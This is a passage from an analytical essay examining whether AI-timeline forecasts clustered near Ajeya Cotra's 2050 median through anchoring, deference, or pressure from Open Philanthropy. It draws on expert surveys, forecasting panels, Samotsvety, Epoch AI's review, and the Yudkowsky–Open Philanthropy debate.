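The researchers' median date stayed about the same during the two years in which Cotra's date was best known. If her forecast moved a few of them towards 2050, the effect was too small to notice. Because the date barely changed, the predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. If they had kept putting AI 45 years away, their median would have moved to about 2067. Most of the 2022 respondents had not answered in 2016, so the stability was not just a result of people remembering their old answers.

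In 2023 the median dropped to 2047, about a dozen years earlier than in the previous survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys. Cotra's median had been public for three years, and she had replaced it with 2040 before either system appeared, so news about AI explains the timing of the drop much better than her report does. The survey also asked a separate, randomly chosen group about the automation of all *occupations*, and their median was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Because the medians for two nearly equivalent questions were 69 years apart, the closeness of 2047 to Cotra's 2050 is not very informative.

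The surveys suggest that her date and the researchers' dates had some common cause. People were giving dates around the middle of the century before she wrote anything, perhaps because they had watched the same slow progress, or because mid-century seemed suitably far off. That common cause can explain a spread of dates from the 2040s to the 2060s, but not 2050 in particular. The researchers' date moved from after 2050 to before it.

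The survey could also have influenced Cotra. She discussed the 2016 results in her report and pointed out that the survey's condition was stricter than hers. Someone who started with the survey's median of 2061 and moved it earlier to allow for an easier target could well have arrived at 2050. But her spreadsheet produced the same date, and no record shows that she chose its inputs with the survey in mind. Her discussion proves only that she knew the survey's median. Because she knew it, later forecasters should not count the two medians as entirely separate evidence.

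### A panel that answered twice

Most surveys question different people each time, so it is hard to tell whether a shift in the results comes from people changing their minds or from a change in who was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Many of these experts work well outside the circle where Cotra's report first spread.

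The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panellists gave probabilities for how important AI would be in 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

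| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters started lower than the experts and moved about twice as far, which closed more than half of the gap between them. That would fit people catching up after being too slow. But most individuals hardly moved. Among participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than that. A shared pull towards one number explains the revisions poorly, because so many participants moved in opposite directions.

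The target year stays at 2040, so this question avoids the drift that affects median dates. A single revision still can't show partial adjustment, but if the figure kept rising in later surveys when there was little news, that would be better evidence of it than most individual forecasters have provided.

There are no earlier answers to compare with the panel's AGI dates. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050, and the superforecasters' were 80% and 2047.

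The experts' date of 2050 resembles Cotra's old median, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts it at 62.5% in about 2057. This date is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it is the one to compare with Cotra's, rather than 2050.

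Asking what the panel will agree on may also encourage people to guess the conventional answer. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport, too. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had misinterpreted an earlier question of this kind.

The panel's forecasts about coding tasks are a better guide to whether its members still underestimated the pace of progress. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

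The experts did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in eight months means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 hours to 8 by 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half years. Someone could have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, and medians from two questions need not be consistent. But a forecaster who starts from today's figure and adds a modest amount would give similar answers, even without having heard of Cotra's report.

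## What forecasters say they relied on

In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked people whose dates they relied on. This is more direct than using panels and surveys, which only suggest which groups were likely to know Cotra's report. Clarke was following up the warning in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that many dates might trace back to the same ten or so people. Clarke also worried that groups of friends might settle on similar dates for no good reason.

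One reader replied with a story from 2018, when more than a dozen people had told the reader that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When the reader asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted expected it. The reader then questioned a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later, so trusting Hassabis had worked out well, but the dozen people who agreed with him added almost no evidence beyond his own opinion.

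### Whom forum users deferred to

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Respondents could name themselves if they relied on their independent impression. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third barely changed the results.

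Some of these sources relied on similar assumptions, so Clarke also grouped them into clusters. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report formed an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, Yudkowsky and his institute formed another, and Kokotajlo was the only member of a third. Cotra, Karnofsky and the report were mostly the same source, because Karnofsky's dates drew on Cotra's model. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources also deferred to people in these clusters, which would mean the survey understated the amount of deference.

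The survey is good evidence that Cotra was the outside source that people in this circle trusted most in 2022, but she had moved her median to 2040 two months before the survey. Anyone who deferred to her current view would have moved towards 2040, and only people who remembered her old median would still have been drawn to 2050. The survey collected names, not dates, so it can't show how many people were in each group.

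The respondents chose to take part, and Clarke doubted that they were representative even of forum users. The survey also didn't measure how much weight they gave each person, so a respondent who named Cotra first might have copied her date or moved their own only a year towards it. There is also no clear line between deferring to someone and checking their argument well enough to call the conclusion your own. One commenter suggested retitling the results "Who do people *claim* to defer to?", noting that people may like to think they have views of their own, even in an anonymous survey.

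A respondent who read the results had this worry. They couldn't remember whether they had named themselves, but thought they might well have, and that they had been too eager to do so. They described what they actually had as confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions partly picked up from the people around them. They said Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years had strongly affected even the views they thought were their own, and that they would give those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

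That last remark describes anchoring almost exactly, since the respondent thought the numbers had influenced them more than the underlying methods justified. But this is one person's guess about what influenced them, and they named an early date as well as Cotra's, so the combined effect may not have been to move their forecast towards 2050.

### How Lifland started from Cotra's report

Lifland gave the clearest account of starting from Cotra's figure and adjusting it. In 2022 a reader asked how he got a median 40 years away. The reader thought the history of other technical challenges suggested about 35 years, and that fast progress in machine learning should shorten that. Lifland replied that he had "originally roughly" started with Cotra's report and added some uncertainty. He then moved his date later because he suspected that a shortage of data or training environments, or an unforeseen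 problem, would hold AI back.

By the time he replied, his median was back at about 2050. He attributed the change to AI's surprising results in mathematics, second thoughts about his reluctance to accept short timelines, and Kokotajlo's work. His earlier probabilities had been similar to Karnofsky's. He now gave TAI about a 20% chance by 2036, up from a little over 10%.

Lifland describes starting from a number and adjusting it, which is how anchoring is supposed to happen, but his account doesn't show that he adjusted too little. His first adjustment made his date about ten years later, which now looks like the wrong direction. If Cotra's median was still influencing him then, it kept his date earlier than it would otherwise have been. When he returned to 2050, his forecast matched hers, so it can't show how much weight he gave her median. His estimate was also not independent of hers,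 because he had built it by editing her forecast.

Lifland wrote that he was adjusting his forecast intuitively, based on how surprising the new results were, without a clear model of which abilities AI still lacked. He said this felt "very brittle". A forecaster without such a model has little basis for deciding how far to move. A reader suggested moving further, since the recent forecasts had all been wrong in the same direction. Lifland answered that an earlier analysis of Metaculus had found weak evidence of the opposite error, with forecasters expecting more AI progress than occurred. That evidence gave him a reason to move cautiously, though it now looks like a poor guide.

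After the same surprise, Lifland also moved his median for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI reached that standard in 2025, so he had moved 14 of the 22 years needed to match the outcome. This is consistent with adjusting only partway from his own earlier median. Cotra's median for TAI probably didn't cause the miss, because it concerned a different event. But one miss is weak evidence, and much of the progress behind the 2025 result came after he made the forecast.

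Lifland later based his dates on different evidence. In a 2026 interview on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that his median for broadly superhuman AI was in the mid-2030s a year before *AI 2027* came out, and that it moved to around 2031 after METR published its time horizons and he extrapolated them.

Other people's opinions still affected the inputs. Lifland thought time horizons would probably grow faster than exponentially, but he wasn't sure the data supported this, and several people seemed to disagree. In his original model, he therefore assigned 45% each to faster-than-exponential and ordinary exponential growth. In the later model, he raised the faster-than-exponential share to about 90%. Readers could not have detected this earlier deference from the model's forecast date alone.

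### From Lifland to Samotsvety and Epoch AI

Lifland also co-founded Samotsvety, a forecasting group that recruited most of its members for their accuracy on other questions. If he passed Cotra's influence on to the group, it could have spread further through Epoch AI's 2023 literature review, which rated both Cotra's and Samotsvety's forecasts highly.

Samotsvety (2022) combined 11 people's forecasts, giving a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. It defined AGI as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. Lifland, who wrote the post, was almost certainly one of the 11, because he thanked ten others for making forecasts. In the post, he ranked the forecasts of AI risk he would defer to, with people such as Cotra and Carlsmith first, Samotsvety second and superforecasters third. He gave little weight to surveys of AI experts or to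 Metaculus, where he guessed that fewer than a fifth of those forecasting AI had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report on AI risk.

The 32% is close to Cotra's original forecast. She had given 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050, and a straight line between them reaches 30% in 2042. Her new forecast, published the month before, implied about 52%. The group might have been anchored on her old numbers, but its members' answers ranged from 10% to 70%, a very wide range for people sharing an anchor. Five members had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined, and were probably less likely to know her report. They gave 26%, so exposure to her work may have made the others' forecasts slightly earlier. This is weak evidence, because Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers before averaging, so the 26% is an average of only three answers.

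Epoch AI then asked Samotsvety for an update, and the group met on 21 January 2023. It published eight individual forecasts without names. It thanked ten people, including Lifland, for joining the discussion "and/or" submitting forecasts, so his forecast may not be among the eight. This time the group forecast when a system would be able to pass a demanding Turing test against a well-informed person. The medians were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. Only one matched Cotra's old date, and six were earlier than her new one.

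The average median was 2041. Four months earlier, most of the same people had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving within a period for which the new median implies about 50%. The group said it had spent more time on the question, used the latest AI systems and relied less on simple historical base rates. The definition of AGI had also changed. The document doesn't mention Cotra's report, although most members had read or skimmed Carlsmith's.

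The forecaster who gave 2060 may have started from Karnofsky's numbers. In its review, Epoch AI drew a curve through Karnofsky's probabilities for 2060 and 2100 to fill in the years he hadn't covered. The curve is nearly identical to the forecast from the person who gave 2060.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
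| Karnofsky, from Epoch AI's curve | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 |
| One Samotsvety member | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |

The 2030 figures most strongly suggest copying. Epoch AI ignored Karnofsky's probability for 2036, which was only a little over 10%, when it drew the curve. The Samotsvety member's 23% for 2030 is therefore much closer to the curve than to what Karnofsky wrote. Epoch AI first published the review before adding Samotsvety's update, so the member could have seen the curve's numbers. The member could also have accepted Karnofsky's later probabilities and drawn a similar curve, or reached the same figures by chance. If the member did copy, this made the group's average median later, since it would have been about 2039 without this forecast.

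### How much Cotra's forecasts affected the review

Eight members of Epoch AI's staff rated how far they trusted each forecast in the review. They kept explicit models apart from forecasts based on judgement, which could already take the models into account. Among the judgement-based forecasts, the weights were:

| Forecast | Median | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
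| Samotsvety | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |

Epoch AI refitted Samotsvety's forecasts before combining them, which is why its median is 2043 and not 2041. Cotra, Karnofsky and Samotsvety together received 69% of the weight. Karnofsky had used Cotra's model, and Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, had once started from her report. Samotsvety's link to Cotra through Lifland is weak. Even if he was one of the eight forecasters and had copied Cotra, his forecast would have had about an eighth of Samotsvety's 0.40 weight, or 5% of the total. He could have influenced the others in discussion, but their dates were spread over 26 years.

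The review's combined forecast of a 57% chance of TAI or AGI by 2050 also barely depends on the forecasts linked to Cotra. Leaving out Cotra and Karnofsky and rescaling the other weights gives 59%, and leaving out Samotsvety as well gives 57% again. Metaculus users could also have read Cotra's report, so it may have influenced the remaining forecasts too.

Cotra's model had a much larger effect on the other half of the review. The staff gave it about half the weight among the explicit models. The combined result was a 27% chance by 2050, compared with about 11% from the remaining models alone, which were mostly based on broad historical patterns. Her work made the overall forecast earlier, and did so openly, because the staff had compared her method with the alternatives and preferred it. Raters who trusted her model more also tended to trust her personal forecast more, with a correlation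 of about 0.6 between the two weights. That is reasonable, since she used the model to produce her forecast, but it means the two halves of the review are not separate checks on each other.

### How much overlapping forecasts are worth

When forecasts overlap, a simple formula shows how many independent ones they are worth. Suppose there are n forecasts, each with a typical error of σ, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The squared typical error of their average is

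σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent forecasts would have a squared error of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, m is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. If each forecast is typically wrong by 15 years, the results for ten forecasts are:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent forecasts | Typical error of the average |
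|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.7 years |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 7.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 11.1 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 13.6 years |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding more people can never make the total worth more than two independent forecasts, and 91 people would be worth 1.98. If Clarke was right that everyone's knowledge came from about ten people, and those ten had also influenced one another, a reader who had seen a hundred stated timelines might have had little more evidence than someone who had seen two.

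Nobody knows how correlated the forecasters' errors are, and we can't infer it from how closely their forecasts agree. Samotsvety calculated a 95% range for its median date, 2024 to 2059, from the spread of its eight members' medians. If all eight had made the same mistake, the spread would have been just as wide, so the range can't be used to detect a shared mistake.

The formula also treats correlated errors the same way whatever their cause. Forecasters will make correlated errors if they anchor on Cotra's number, trust her for good reasons, or misread the same trend in computing. How much a reader should believe a cluster of dates depends on the size of the overlap, whatever its cause, and on how the reader combines the forecasts. A weighted average such as Epoch AI's doesn't add confidence just because more forecasts agree, whereas multiplying the odds does.

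### When Cotra began to defer

About a year after the *AI Timelines* discussion, Cotra wrote in its comments that she had come to defer to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She trusted employees of AI companies less on this question, although they had even more practical experience. In her view, they didn't think as rigorously about the underlying arguments, and some had wrongly predicted AGI for dates as early as 2020, as one might expect given their incentives and social surroundings.

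She also had evidence of her own. In late 2023 she began funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and she expected AI to master them in two to three years. A year later, it seemed on course to do so in a year to a year and a half. But she had also expected agents to be booking flights and ordering simple goods by then, and they were still useless to her. She couldn't tell whether this meant the test results would translate poorly into real work. On that point, she wrote, she was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that it didn't much matter, though her own intuitions were more cautious.

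Cotra distinguishes unusually clearly between her independent impression and her final view. If she was right about herself, deference made her date earlier than her own judgement would have, whereas pressure to stay near her old median would have made it later.

Greenblatt's view was not independent of Cotra's either. Reviewing the same discussion, he placed himself about halfway between the dates that Cotra and Kokotajlo had given in it. Cotra's median for automating remote work had been 13 years away and Kokotajlo's 4, and Greenblatt used the geometric mean, which is √(13 × 4), or about 7 years. By then, Cotra's timelines were very similar to Greenblatt's. Kokotajlo later deferred partly to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast AI was speeding up programmers, and Lifland had once credited both Cotra and Kokotajlo.

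A commenter on Clarke's original post joked about hoping to catch some "deference cycles", and this comes close to one. It took about four years, and the people involved deferred on different questions and had evidence of their own, so they were not simply passing one number around until it returned to its source. The risk is that one of them might hear their own old opinion from somebody they trust and count it as confirmation.

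Deference can also go out of date. Someone who wrote "I defer to Ajeya" in early 2022 and never checked again would have kept 2050 as their date even as she moved hers to 2040 and then to about 2036. At first that would have been ordinary trust in a better-informed source. Once she had abandoned 2050, her authority no longer supported it, and giving it further weight because of her would have been anchoring.

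### What people can know about their own influences

Forecasters can usually say what they read and whom they talked to, and sometimes in what order. Lifland knew that he had started from Cotra's report, but he could not observe the date he would have given if he had never seen it.

Forecasters are probably more believable when they say they borrowed a view than when they say they formed it themselves, because they earn more respect for seeming independent. Lifland and Cotra therefore had little reason to invent their reliance on others. The respondents in Clarke's survey who named themselves as the source of their views did have a reason to exaggerate, even if only to themselves, so the survey's count of independent views is more likely to be too high than too low.

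One remedy is for forecasters to state their independent impression separately from their final view. According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the idea seems to go back to the blog Overcoming Bias, where commenter Rolf Nelson complained that people had no accepted term for the opinion each person held "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Hal Finney then wrote a post there about why the concept mattered.

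Suppose five people have independent impressions of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050, and each then moves halfway to the group's average of 2040. They publish 2035, 2037.5, 2040, 2042.5 and 2045. The average is still 2040, but the range has shrunk from 20 years to 10, so a reader who sees only the published dates will think the independent impressions were much closer together than they were. If a sixth person joins and also moves halfway to 2040, the new average will count the first five people's views twice, because the sixth forecast already includes them. Publishing each person's independent impression alongside their adjusted forecast would avoid both problems.

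One commenter on Clarke's post described people who adopt a smarter person's estimate and discard the model that produced their own. Their date may become more accurate, but they no longer know what evidence should change it. The alternative is to keep a separate impression alongside the adopted estimate, but the same commenter found that the two tend to "bleed into each other over time".

An independent impression leaves out trust in other people's beliefs, but it can still be anchored on a number the forecaster has seen. Somebody could honestly set aside Cotra's authority, go through the arguments again, and still start from 2050 because they remember that date. They would report the result as independent, which would be correct by the usual definition.

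Writing down a date before reading anyone else's would prevent anchoring, but most people who now forecast AI have already seen the well-known dates. Lifland used a partial substitute for one input to the newer AI Futures model. He told AXRP that he first judged how hard it would be for AI to progress between tasks of different lengths, such as from tasks that take a person 100 years to ones that take 500. He did this without knowing what value his judgements would imply for the input, then chose the value that fitted them best. This makes it harder to steer a model towards a familiar date, though the judgements were still intuitive and he also gave some weight to how well the value matched past data.

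## Whether the funder's position kept other forecasts near 2050

Some of Cotra's readers may have had a financial reason to stay near her median, whether or not they trusted her. She worked for Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. People who wanted its money might have thought it unwise to give a date far from 2050.

This kind of pressure differs from anchoring and deference because it changes what researchers write without changing what they believe. For example, a researcher might privately expect TAI in 2035 but write 2045 in a grant application. Readers of the application can't tell that the researcher expects an earlier date, and if enough researchers do the same, published dates will cluster near the funder's. Newcomers may then take the cluster as evidence and come to believe those dates themselves.

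### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky asked insiders to correct an account he had been giving in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it, especially in Oxford, had thought AI was thirty or more years away and had a 10% or lower chance of ruining humanity. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding, and that the organisation had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's report and Carlsmith's report on AI risk represented its view, and that his institute should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises.

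He already accepted that staff had discussed other views, but as contrary evidence he wanted cases from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in which people who forecast earlier dates had controlled substantial funding, or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such dates. In the replies, he suggested that the organisation selected people who agreed with it and that researchers knew implicitly "where their bread is buttered". He did not estimate how much each factor contributed.

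Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy held a median of about thirty years, that it based grants on this median, and that the median changed other people's forecasts. The organisation could have held the median without basing grants on it, or based grants on it without changing anyone's forecast.

Most of the evidence comes from what people remembered three to nine years later, and many of them had a stake in the answer. Karnofsky had led the organisation, one of the main respondents had worked for a group it funded, and Yudkowsky's institute had sought funding from it. Documents and forecasts written at the time deserve more weight.

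### What Open Philanthropy believed

The fullest reply on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* came from a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, almost certainly Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate there and now works at DeepMind. He agreed that, if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole in about 2020, they would be a median AI timeline of roughly thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin. He said he knew this partly from private information, but that the summary left out a lot of detail. William MacAskill, replying to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, had the impression that people in Open Philanthropy's circle generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

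*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) supports Shah's summary. It reported that the contest's judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Every judge's median was thus later than 2043, although Cotra had moved her median for TAI to 2040 seven months earlier. Part of the gap may come from the contest's definition of AGI, which required AI that could cheaply learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks. Cotra's 2020 forecast implies a chance of about 30% by the same date, near the middle of the judges' range. The width of that range shows that her colleagues had not simply adopted her figure.

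Some of Open Philanthropy's numbers are older than Cotra's report. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI and, according to Open Philanthropy, argued for more than a 10% chance of it by 2036. Karnofsky gave nearly the same probability in 2021, so he had not taken it from Cotra. If he was anchored on a number for 2036, it was probably his own earlier estimate.

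The public median may also have been later than some insiders' own estimates. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous.

Davidson's model, which put AGI in 2043, came out two months after ChatGPT. Someone who had worked on its engineering said the basic model and argument existed by December 2021 and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. Shah rejected the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until earlier dates became respectable, arguing that a large, slow organisation could hardly have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy and polished a long report in two months. Even if the delay was innocent, people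 who deferred to Open Philanthropy in 2022 could see Cotra's forecast of 2050 but not the newer model.

### Which dates the grants were aimed at

The claim that the thirty-year median steered grants has less support. In the 2016 post, Karnofsky said that his belief in at least a 10% chance of arrival within twenty years was important for giving AI such a high priority. He was relying on the chance of an early arrival, which a median does not show.

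Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff believed they could do more good in those scenarios, whether or not they were the most likely ones. For example, if there is a 15% chance of TAI by 2036, and a grant does ten times as much good in that case as otherwise, the early scenarios contribute 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the grant's expected value and all the others contribute 0.85. A funder with a median of 2050 would then expect about 64% of the grant's value to come from scenarios where TAI arrives by 2036, and should plan mainly for them.

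Karnofsky said that while he oversaw the work on AI risk, from 2016 to 2022, he spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He also argued that predicting well and deciding well are separate skills. Many people who forecast the earliest dates had wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy, and he thought that following their advice would often have led to worse grants.

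Yudkowsky answered that funders who think the danger is distant and unlikely, but pay for papers "just in case", tend to get harmful papers. If he is right, the median could have affected the quality of the research even when the money was meant for early scenarios.

Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving Yudkowsky's institute between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and had chosen the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. The commenter linked this concern to the institute's poor reputation among academics, not to its forecast dates for AI. Nobody in the exchange compared successful and rejected applications. Comparing similar proposals from people who forecast early and late dates would be a much better test than anyone's memory of the organisation's intentions.

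### The worldview contest

Yudkowsky also cited a contest in which Open Philanthropy paid for challenges to its views on AI. He said that all the money had predictably gone to people arguing for later dates and lower risk, and that everyone could see from this what sort of disagreement the organisation wanted.

Entrants to Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed six winners from 135 submissions and a separate award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament.

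| Winner | Prize | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, on what financial markets expect | $50,000 | Timing |
| Pope, on analogies between AI and evolution | $50,000 | Risk |
| Wheaton, on deceptive AI | $37,500 | Risk |
| Freitas-Groff, on estimates from comparable events | $37,500 | Risk |
| Cohen, on AI that learns by imitation | $25,000 | Risk |
| Bates, on uncertainty in risk estimates | $25,000 | Risk |
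| Forecasting Research Institute (separate award) | $75,000 | Both |

Yudkowsky was right about the general direction, and Schukraft acknowledged that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was. But only one of the six winning essays was about timing, and it received $50,000 of the $225,000 awarded, or 22%. Adding the tournament, whose superforecasters gave late dates, brings the share to $125,000 of $300,000, or 42%. Marius Hobbhahn's essay arguing for earlier dates than Cotra's won nothing. Neither did an essay by Ted Sanders, who had argued that AGI was not coming soon. He was surprised that the judges had mostly chosen essays about risk.

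Schukraft said the winners' scepticism was unsurprising because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the organisation's worldview. This explanation is incomplete, since a strong case for AGI by 2030 would also have challenged judges who put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 45% or less. The judges may have preferred sceptical essays or received more of them. Counting how many of the 135 entries argued for earlier dates would help settle this.

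Schukraft and Favaloro kept the judges anonymous so that entrants would not aim at one person's beliefs. However, they also published the judges' range of probabilities and said that work by Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Davidson broadly represented the panel's views, so entrants who wanted to please the judges could still tell roughly what the panel believed.

The contest also came too late to explain why anyone stayed near 2050 in 2021. Open Philanthropy announced its plans for the contest on 21 November 2022 (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*) and chose the winners the following September. By then ChatGPT had been out for most of a year, and Yudkowsky himself had ruled out evidence from after its release. The prizes could still have influenced later readers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought several of the winning essays were weak, worried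 that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's choice because of the organization's status and add the essays to reading lists.

### Forecasters who might have wanted to please the funder

Yudkowsky made a similar accusation about superforecasters. He said a funder could hire a group of them and get a 1% chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The 2022 tournament produced a figure of about 2%, but Open Philanthropy had not funded it. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. The organisers could have been hoping for such a grant, but that is a weaker charge than saying the funder hired the forecasters.

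One commenter pointed out that the superforecasters expected far less spending on computation than Cotra did. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy by agreeing with it, their forecasts should have been closer to hers. Yudkowsky suggested that they, or the institutions they worked with, might have sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted forecasts with later dates and lower risk than its own. The commenter replied that one could just as easily imagine it wanting forecasts more extreme than its own, so that its own would look moderate. Without independent evidence of what the funder wanted, the theory could explain almost any forecast. Yudkowsky accepted that he should give more weight to the possibility that the superforecasters were honest but bad at forecasting AI.

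Open Philanthropy did pay for another set of forecasts, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned through the forecasting company Hypermind. These also badly underestimated AI progress. As a check, Steinhardt consulted skilled forecasters who specialised in AI, and he said they were surprised too. When forecasting AI performance on a set of mathematics problems, the better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. Someone trying to stay near a funder's preferred answer would have had less reason to adjust so quickly.

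### Whether researchers moved towards 2050

Shah remembered a lot of deference to Open Philanthropy in some communities. He guessed that people deferred more because they thought its staff reasoned well than because it had money, and he compared this to how people on LessWrong defer to Yudkowsky. He thought people in both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

Shah also said that the funder's staff tried to avoid influencing the researchers they funded. When he was at the Berkeley centre, he once asked an employee for their view on a question, and they declined to give it because they didn't want grantees to overfit to their beliefs. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his group was too opinionated to adopt a funder's views without question, though he conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway. Yudkowsky, by contrast, remembered staff telling him which premises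 to address. Both memories could be accurate if different employees behaved differently. After Cotra's report became public, researchers could read its forecast even if employees kept their own opinions about timelines private.

Shah's forecasts show how the biological anchors report could influence someone without any pressure from a funder. He said that, if forced to give an opinion, he was most influenced by that report, the models descended from it and METR's time horizons. He considered this a bad way to forecast AI, but better than all the others. He argued that someone who starts with only vague views can reasonably change them a lot in response to a shaky argument, if it has some connection to reality.

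Another commenter objected that people can make weak arguments for any date, so finding one for 2050 should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose you give TAI a 20% chance of arriving within a few years of 2050, and you think an argument as good as Cotra's would turn up 60% of the time if that date were right and 50% if the date were wrong. The argument should then raise your probability only to 23%. If it would turn up just 10% of the time if the date were wrong, your probability should rise to 60%. Shah thought the report was better than a weak argument, though he said the evidence for some of its biological comparisons was very thin. Two readers could therefore give Cotra's date very different weights without either being anchored.

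The best record of what people near Open Philanthropy believed before Cotra's report comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In 2017 he asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the university, to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each year, without seeing one another's curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their overall median was 2034, 17 years away, which contradicts Yudkowsky's description of Oxford. Nobody in the exchange mentioned a second round, but if Ord had repeated the exercise in 2021 and found that the six people with early dates had moved towards 2050, that would have been good evidence that Cotra's report or her employer's standing had influenced them.
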